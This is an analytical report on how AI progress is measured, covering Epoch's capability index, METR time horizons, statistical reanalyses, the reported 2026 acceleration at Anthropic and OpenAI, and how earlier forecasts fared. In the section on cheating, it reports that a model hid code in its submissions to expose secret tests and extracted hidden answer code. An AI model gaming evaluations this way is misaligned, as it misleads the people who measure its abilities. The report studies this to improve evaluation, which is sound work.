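| Score on the benchmark | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
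|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Straight line from 0% to 100% | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Arctangent curve, which nears 100% more slowly | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Progress is steady in the first row, slows in the second and speeds up in the third, although the scores are the same. The data don't always show which curve is right. Lewis cites an Epoch AI comparison in which the logistic curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted its benchmark scores almost equally well, each explaining about 87% of the variation.

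The problem is smaller for the ECI than for a single benchmark. The ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks, so a model near the top of one is often in the middle of another, where the curves differ less. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would mostly affect fine detail, such as the gap between two successive versions of Gemini. But the overall picture's stability is weak evidence that the ECI's steps are equal, because the chart also looks much the same when every score is replaced with the model's rank, with a correlation of about 0.97. Ranks can't measure speed, since a company could make them rise faster just by releasing the same improvement in ten instalments.

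### Why time horizons look explosive

METR's formula for time horizons has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

The charts look so different because Epoch AI plots *C* itself, while METR reports the horizon, which grows exponentially as its logarithm rises. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points more of METR's tasks. If a model with a one-hour horizon completes half the tasks, later models would compare like this:

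| Tasks completed | 50% | 56% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The first row rises in a straight line and the second rises ever more steeply, but both describe the same results. Taking the second row as the true size of each gain leads to the odd conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than the whole earlier history of AI. METR's corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes, which is more than the total up to Opus 4.5. The same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

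The three measures of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 differ just as much. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on an early version of the ECI, and about 30 times as large when measured by time horizons in minutes. Most people thought it was smaller than the earlier step.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come partly from how long people take on harder tasks. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and a less able person takes some constant multiple of the time a more able person takes. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication table might need several times as long as an adult to work out 7 × 8, and the adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam. If task times do follow this pattern, steady gains in ability would produce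 exponential growth in horizons.

One reply is that time is the right unit, because employers pay for labour by the hour and a system that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. Lewis gives this argument only a little weight. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR went from finding in its experiments that AI slowed developers down by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by at most about 20%. Still, hours have a meaning outside the benchmark, so a forecast of a 167-hour horizon, unlike a forecast of 170 on the ECI, describes something people could check.

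### Benchmarks built around current models

Researchers design benchmarks to tell apart the models that exist now or will exist soon. As models change, the tests change too, which can alter the slope of a measured trend even if the models are improving steadily.

Suppose that reasoning improves by two points a year and all other skills by one. An index that gives the two categories equal weight rises by 1.5 points a year. Then researchers publish many new tests of reasoning, which raises its weight to 80%. The index now rises by 1.8 points a year, 20% faster than before, although both categories are still improving at the same rates.

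Lewis thinks something like this could explain why the ECI has risen faster since 2024. Reasoning models arrived then, but researchers also released a wave of benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 or later have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, as this explanation would predict. WeirdML, the coding benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, has low discrimination.

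The evidence is far from conclusive, as Lewis says. The same pattern would appear if progress really had accelerated and the new benchmarks also happened to separate models more sharply. Older benchmarks may also seem to separate models less sharply simply because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum.

METR's original task suite also combines different sets of tasks. The shortest are 66 small software actions, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. Scores began to grow faster at about the point where models finished the first set and moved on to the second. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model improves from 90% to 95% reliability per step, its chance of completing a ten-step task without an error rises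 from 35% to 60%. The accelerations in METR's data and in the ECI may therefore not independently confirm each other.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

In an October 2026 reanalysis, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They combined this with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together.

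The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

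The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and it moved some of their estimates outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore show general ability at software tasks more accurately than it shows how long a task each model can do.

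Six attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, because the results of repeated attempts are correlated. If every attempt were independent, a model should get the same result each time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%.

### An S-curve tested by later models

Another objection is that METR's data on horizons over time also fit an S-shaped curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued this in February 2026 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They found an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, on 6 June 2025.

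The paper's S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison favours the S-curve, which was chosen to minimise errors in the horizons themselves. METR minimises errors in the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for a short horizon and a long one.

Later models ruled out this S-curve. A curve of this type reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the maximum could be no more than about 4.6 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for that model, 5.3 hours, is above this maximum.

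The same paper offered a second model, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model curve had its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's trend of doubling every seven months, extended from o3, gives a time horizon of roughly eight hours for July 2026. If about half the growth was still to come at that point, the plateau would be near 16 hours, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in November. The levelling-off had not appeared by then, though the comparison is rough because the task suite had changed.

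The idea behind the second model holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend means predicting that developers will keep finding breakthroughs as important as reasoning. The faster growth in 2026 is consistent with this, since pretraining had begun to improve again.

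METR doesn't fit S-curves because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown to fit, tiny differences in the data can produce completely different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's updated data. All four matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

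### Errors in human times and in the fitted curve

The human timings add further uncertainty. Horizons may be off by a factor of 2.3, as mentioned earlier. METR's average also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more able people, which could bias the estimated doubling time. The published data aren't enough to test for this. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have taken 32 hours to do the long tasks. The horizon would then have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. If the harder tasks went to less able people instead,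 growth would be slower than it appears.

The choice of fitted curve adds further error. METR reported in March that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to one model, its 50% horizon would be about 1.6 times its 80% horizon, instead of the usual five times. Forecasts of when AI will become reliable are therefore less certain than forecasts of when it will succeed half the time.

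The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as METR has warned. Better results on short tasks can likewise lower the 50% horizon. Lewis found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon would have been about 25% lower, because the best-fitting curve would be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Since a horizon can fall when a model does better, it is a poor guide to small differences between models.

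### Where the tasks run out

The original suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so METR would have to extend the fitted curve beyond its last data point to estimate a 40-hour horizon. Using the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.86), a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed at 56% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon at 70%. On ten such tasks, the two models should differ by only one or two successes, which could easily be luck.

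The problem worsened in 2026. The hard software tasks that METR gave Claude Mythos 5 in June could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Longer tasks can extend the range of measurement, as they did in METR's November update. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again there, time horizons could jump without much improvement in the models.

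Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

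| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over 16 months of progress at the rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Neither extreme is right, because counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate the ability of a model that might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If newer models cheat more often, the way these attempts are counted also changes the slope of the trend.

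METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Another criticism is that the tasks are unlike most work. They come with complete instructions, don't depend on earlier conversations, and produce results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, unclear aims, and knowledge that nobody wrote down.

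METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. It found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR defends the trend by pointing to similar growth in other fields and on messier software tasks.

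Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, doubts that the other fields provide independent support. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin points out that many of those horizons rely on annotators' guesses about how long the tasks would take people, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. If the same faults affect every trend, their agreement is only weak evidence.

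Horizons may also lack a clear meaning outside software. For a horizon to be meaningful, the time people take on a task has to predict whether AI will fail it. It predicts this well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite April 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had the same problem with video understanding. If AI fails at five-minute tasks almost as often as at five-hour ones, a small improvement could multiply the horizon many times over.

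Direct tests on real work avoid some of these problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, so a model can lead an index and still fall short at an ordinary job.

### Which claims about progress survive

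Claims about which model is more capable are the most secure. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks without estimating a horizon for either. The order becomes doubtful when two models are close together or have different strengths. It can also be meaningful to say that one gap is much larger than another. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where most people would agree that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland, though no one could give the distances.

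People can also establish when a model first completed a particular project or proved a particular theorem without assuming that the steps on any capability scale are equal. Forecasting such dates is harder, but the errors are manageable. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date at which models reach a given horizon shifts by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months at the November rate. This holds only for tasks similar to those used to measure the horizons. A forecast that AI will take over month-long projects at work also depends on how well those tasks represent the projects.

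A claim about the speed of AI progress needs to name the quantity that is growing. METR's data support the claim that time horizons on its software tasks have doubled every few months, but not that AI is becoming exponentially more capable, since the same results form a nearly straight line on another reasonable scale. Similarly, the finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before rests partly on an internal version of the ECI, as Cotra notes. "Twice" is then a ratio of index points, and a different curve could have made it larger or smaller.

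Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because a dollar of revenue or a lost job matters in its own right. Economic measures also have true units, so it makes sense to say that a company's revenue doubled. But they lag behind what models can do and depend on prices, habits and competition. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, which may have little to do with how much more capable the new model is.

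Some comparisons of speed don't require a scale with equal steps. If one company took a year to get from the level of one model to that of a better one, and a rival covered the same distance in six months, the rival was faster over that stretch on any scale. A sudden change of speed is also hard to attribute to unequal steps. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a gradual curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp bend. The scale could account for the bend only if the size of its steps changed abruptly at exactly the level that models had reached, as Lewis suspects it did in 2024. A bend on the same date in measures with quite different tests would be much stronger evidence than a bend in one measure that progress itself had sped up.

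## Whether progress sped up in 2026, and why

Internal company data published in November 2026 show two sharp changes in trend. Anthropic's scores on a capability index began to rise faster in about October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in about February 2026. Indices that compare models from across the industry show no matching change in early 2026. The case for a speed-up is therefore fairly strong for Anthropic but much weaker for the industry as a whole.

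### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and whether AI was the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, it had access to data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's results.

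The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone also fit a different account, in which Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that account hard to defend. A jump combined with a faster pace is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by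 a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data quite well.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

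The figure of 1.4 fits the main finding least well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent year look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so mixing the companies' scores distorts the trend. dprkay puts the recent slope at 29 index points a year. If that slope holds in both calculations, a speed-up of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, and a speed-up of 1.4 implies about 21. Most of the disagreement would then be about how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025.

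These figures come mainly from well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

### How much of it METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI has raised the pace by about 80% of its old level, and without AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI has raised the pace by about a quarter of its old level. In either case, AI would have to increase the output of researchers' own labour by more than it increases the pace of progress.

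The guess applies less to late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger role then. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so its estimate is about AI helping human researchers.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the full version, says the redactions include the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

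The investigators still had doubts despite having more evidence. METR describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within its team. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their assessment probably doesn't just reflect their expectations. It is best treated as the judgement of well-informed investigators. The published data support a speed-up but provide little evidence about its cause.

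Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

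### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on 22 November. It measured them all on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he wanted developers to have a common measure to base safety standards on.

In the two-line fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The loss is an average of negative natural logarithms, as Raschka notes, so a fall of 0.022 multiplies the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the true next token by e^0.022, an increase of about 2%. A fall of 0.156 increases it by 17%.

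On the second line, the loss falls as far in about half a year as it did in more than three years on the first. The fit leaves out an unreleased model, which has an even lower loss.

The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets ratios of roughly four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. With only 13 models, a few of them can change the fitted line a lot. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so part of the fall in loss in early 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger network.

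OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the first line. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has about 11% higher loss per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress made by 2024 and exaggerates the contrast with later progress. The switch can't explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

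Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its set of held-out text is small. One of Ord's worries is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which developers have trained recent models on more heavily. Such models could improve much faster on OpenAI's test than at predicting text in general.

Some evidence counts against that worry. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three were strongly correlated. Using one instead of another hardly changed the study's main result. But a correlation among 19 models released over 18 months doesn't rule out a change in one company's training mix. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

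### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But by definition, loss leaves out whatever a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so the levels and slopes of their losses can't be compared directly, but each company's pace in 2026 can be compared with its own earlier pace.

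Two companies with separate tests found a faster fall in the same year, so measurement error alone is a less likely explanation. The second curve also suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold change is a poor guide to how much pretraining has sped up elsewhere.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

If base models suddenly became much better at prediction, their scores on other tests should have risen faster too. But Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break in its trend at that time. Kinniment and colleagues described the MCI in METR's November update.

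Part of the answer is that lower pretraining loss had contributed little to OpenAI's earlier gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models, that 22-point gain amounts to about 16 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability while hardly changing the loss.

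A short calculation gives the size of bend to expect. Let *s* be the share of an index's growth that used to come from falling loss, and let *R* be how many times faster the loss now falls. If everything else contributes as much as before, and each unit of loss is worth the same number of points, then:

speed-up of the index = 1 + (R − 1) × s

| Share of growth from falling loss | R = 4 | R = 7 | R = 10 |
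|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The bend would be obvious if falling loss accounted for 50% of progress, but could easily be lost in the noise if the share were 5%. Ivanov's estimates imply a share close to half for open-weight models, because the best models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year while scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9. OpenAI's share must have been much smaller while its loss was nearly flat. The puzzle remains, but it is less striking than a sevenfold change suggests, especially since one company's loss affects only part of an industry-wide index.

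Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed another explanation on 5 December. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Longer reasoning gives some models many more correct answers but helps others little. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the ECI and MCI, so progress in this skill can raise scores even if text-prediction loss stays the same.

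As an invented example, suppose better use of output tokens once added 14 points a year to the index and lower loss added 2. If lower loss now adds 14 and better use of tokens adds 2, the loss is falling seven times as fast, but the index still rises by 16 points a year. It would be a strange coincidence for one source of progress to slow down just as the other sped up, unless OpenAI had moved people and computing power from one to the other, or its newer models had less left to gain from longer reasoning.

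METR published the idea as a note, a format that gets less review than its research reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports the first half of the idea, that scores can rise without the loss falling, but doesn't show that this kind of progress slowed in 2026.

The lack of a bend in the industry-wide trend is easier to reconcile with the finding about Anthropic, because that trend follows the best models, whichever company makes them. If one company leads by 6 points and improves by 16 a year, a rival improving by 29 a year needs about five and a half months to catch up. Until then, the rival's speed-up has no effect on the best score. Anthropic's highest AECI scores also include unreleased models, which a public index can't cover.

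### Rival explanations

#### Catching up after a flat period

OpenAI's data fit a simple explanation that doesn't involve AI systems doing research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that people in the industry widely believed OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it could already have been using. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, and estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run.

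If that is right, the recent slope is temporary. Averaged over the four years to November 2026, METR's two fitted lines give a fall of about 0.047 a year, roughly double the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. A company that had applied its ideas as they came might have seen a steady fall at about that rate. Anthropic's curve supports this reading, because Anthropic had less catching up to do and its curve bent less. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall somewhat faster without a flat period beforehand, so catching up probably doesn't explain all of the speed-up.

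#### More computing power

More compute alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change, even if every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, without diminishing returns. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow 5^7-fold, or about 78,000-fold, a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold a year. A company could do that once if it had been holding back, so compute is more plausible as part of the catching-up explanation than as a lasting cause.

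*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump at Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, may have come from an unusually large amount of compute. Leaks had described a new class of models larger than the company's Opus models. If so, later models might return to a slower pace, though perhaps still a faster one than before. But the analysis had no reliable compute estimates for recent models. METR had much better evidence on this point because it saw Anthropic's own figures, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

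#### A single change of method

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024, argues that Anthropic may simply have had a familiar speed-up later than its rival. ECI scores for the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Sorted by company, the scores show that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

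Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier didn't speed up fourfold. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the second break shouldn't have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning.

This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI mattered then. It is less convincing for 2026, when Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster, because reinforcement learning does not directly change a base model's loss. METR also had data on the company's reinforcement learning when it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Even the 2024 break had more than one possible cause. Epoch AI found that developers began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them within the same few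 months.

#### Research done by AI

Of these explanations, only AI assistance predicts further acceleration. METR's investigators support it, and it fits the timing of a speedup in 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly. It fits a speedup in late 2025 less well, because a company has to use a good agent for some time before the agent's help can affect a finished model.

These explanations are also compatible. Reinforcement learning may have produced good coding agents, which then sped up work on pretraining. In that case, a change of method started the acceleration and AI labour kept it going, as METR's account of Anthropic implies. At OpenAI, catching up probably explains a large part of the fall in loss. Nobody has published an estimate of AI's share there comparable to METR's for Anthropic.

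### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. That chart would be especially useful because the explanations predict different things about it:

| Main cause | Loss plotted against compute | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | New models lie on the old curve, further along | Slows when compute growth slows |
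| Catching up | New models drop below the old curve in one burst | Slows once the backlog is used up |
| Reinforcement learning | Little change | Faster than before, but steady |
| Research done by AI | New models fall further and further below the old curve | Keeps rising, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly |

The chart couldn't show whether ideas came from AI or from people, since both would lower the loss at a given amount of compute. To show that, a company would have to publish a dated list of its main improvements, with a record of who or what proposed, built and tested each one. The company could keep the technical details vague and still reveal what share of the gains depended on AI. Monthly figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning would similarly test nostalgebraist's explanation.

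METR's idea about output tokens is easier to test. Researchers could run OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 on the same benchmarks with and without a strict limit on output tokens. If the idea is right, scores under the limit should start rising faster in early 2026, when the loss starts falling faster, while scores without the limit should stay on their old trend.

The public ECI will provide a test without new disclosures. If Anthropic keeps improving at its recent pace and its released models stay in the lead, the trend for the industry's best models will steepen too. If that trend stays straight through 2027, either Anthropic's speed-up was temporary or the internal index exaggerated it.

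## How earlier forecasts fared and how uncertain an extrapolation is

Nobody can tell yet whether the speed-up of 2026 will last, but enough older predictions can now be checked to show how well people forecast AI. Most forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated the pace of progress by a wide margin, while several of the best-known forecasts from early 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred.

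### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first predictions with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
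| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising altered images) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had predicted just over 50% on MATH for 2025. Steinhardt considered that surprisingly high at the time, but a model reached that score three years early.

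The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecaster can be roughly right about the pace and still be badly wrong about the score on a given day.

Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023, with more success. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, while the contest's professional forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had listed the likely sources of improvement in advance, and most of them came about. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that people who study why scores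 are rising can forecast a year ahead reasonably well.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The four outcomes were closely related, so a single mistake about the general pace of AI could have produced all four misses. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 500 by the experts' forecasts and less than one in 30,000 by the superforecasters'.

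The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low AI forecasts therefore didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

On the 38 questions the institute could score, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolation only modestly, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, and such a rule does well on those.

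By 2025 forecasters had become much more accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
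| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

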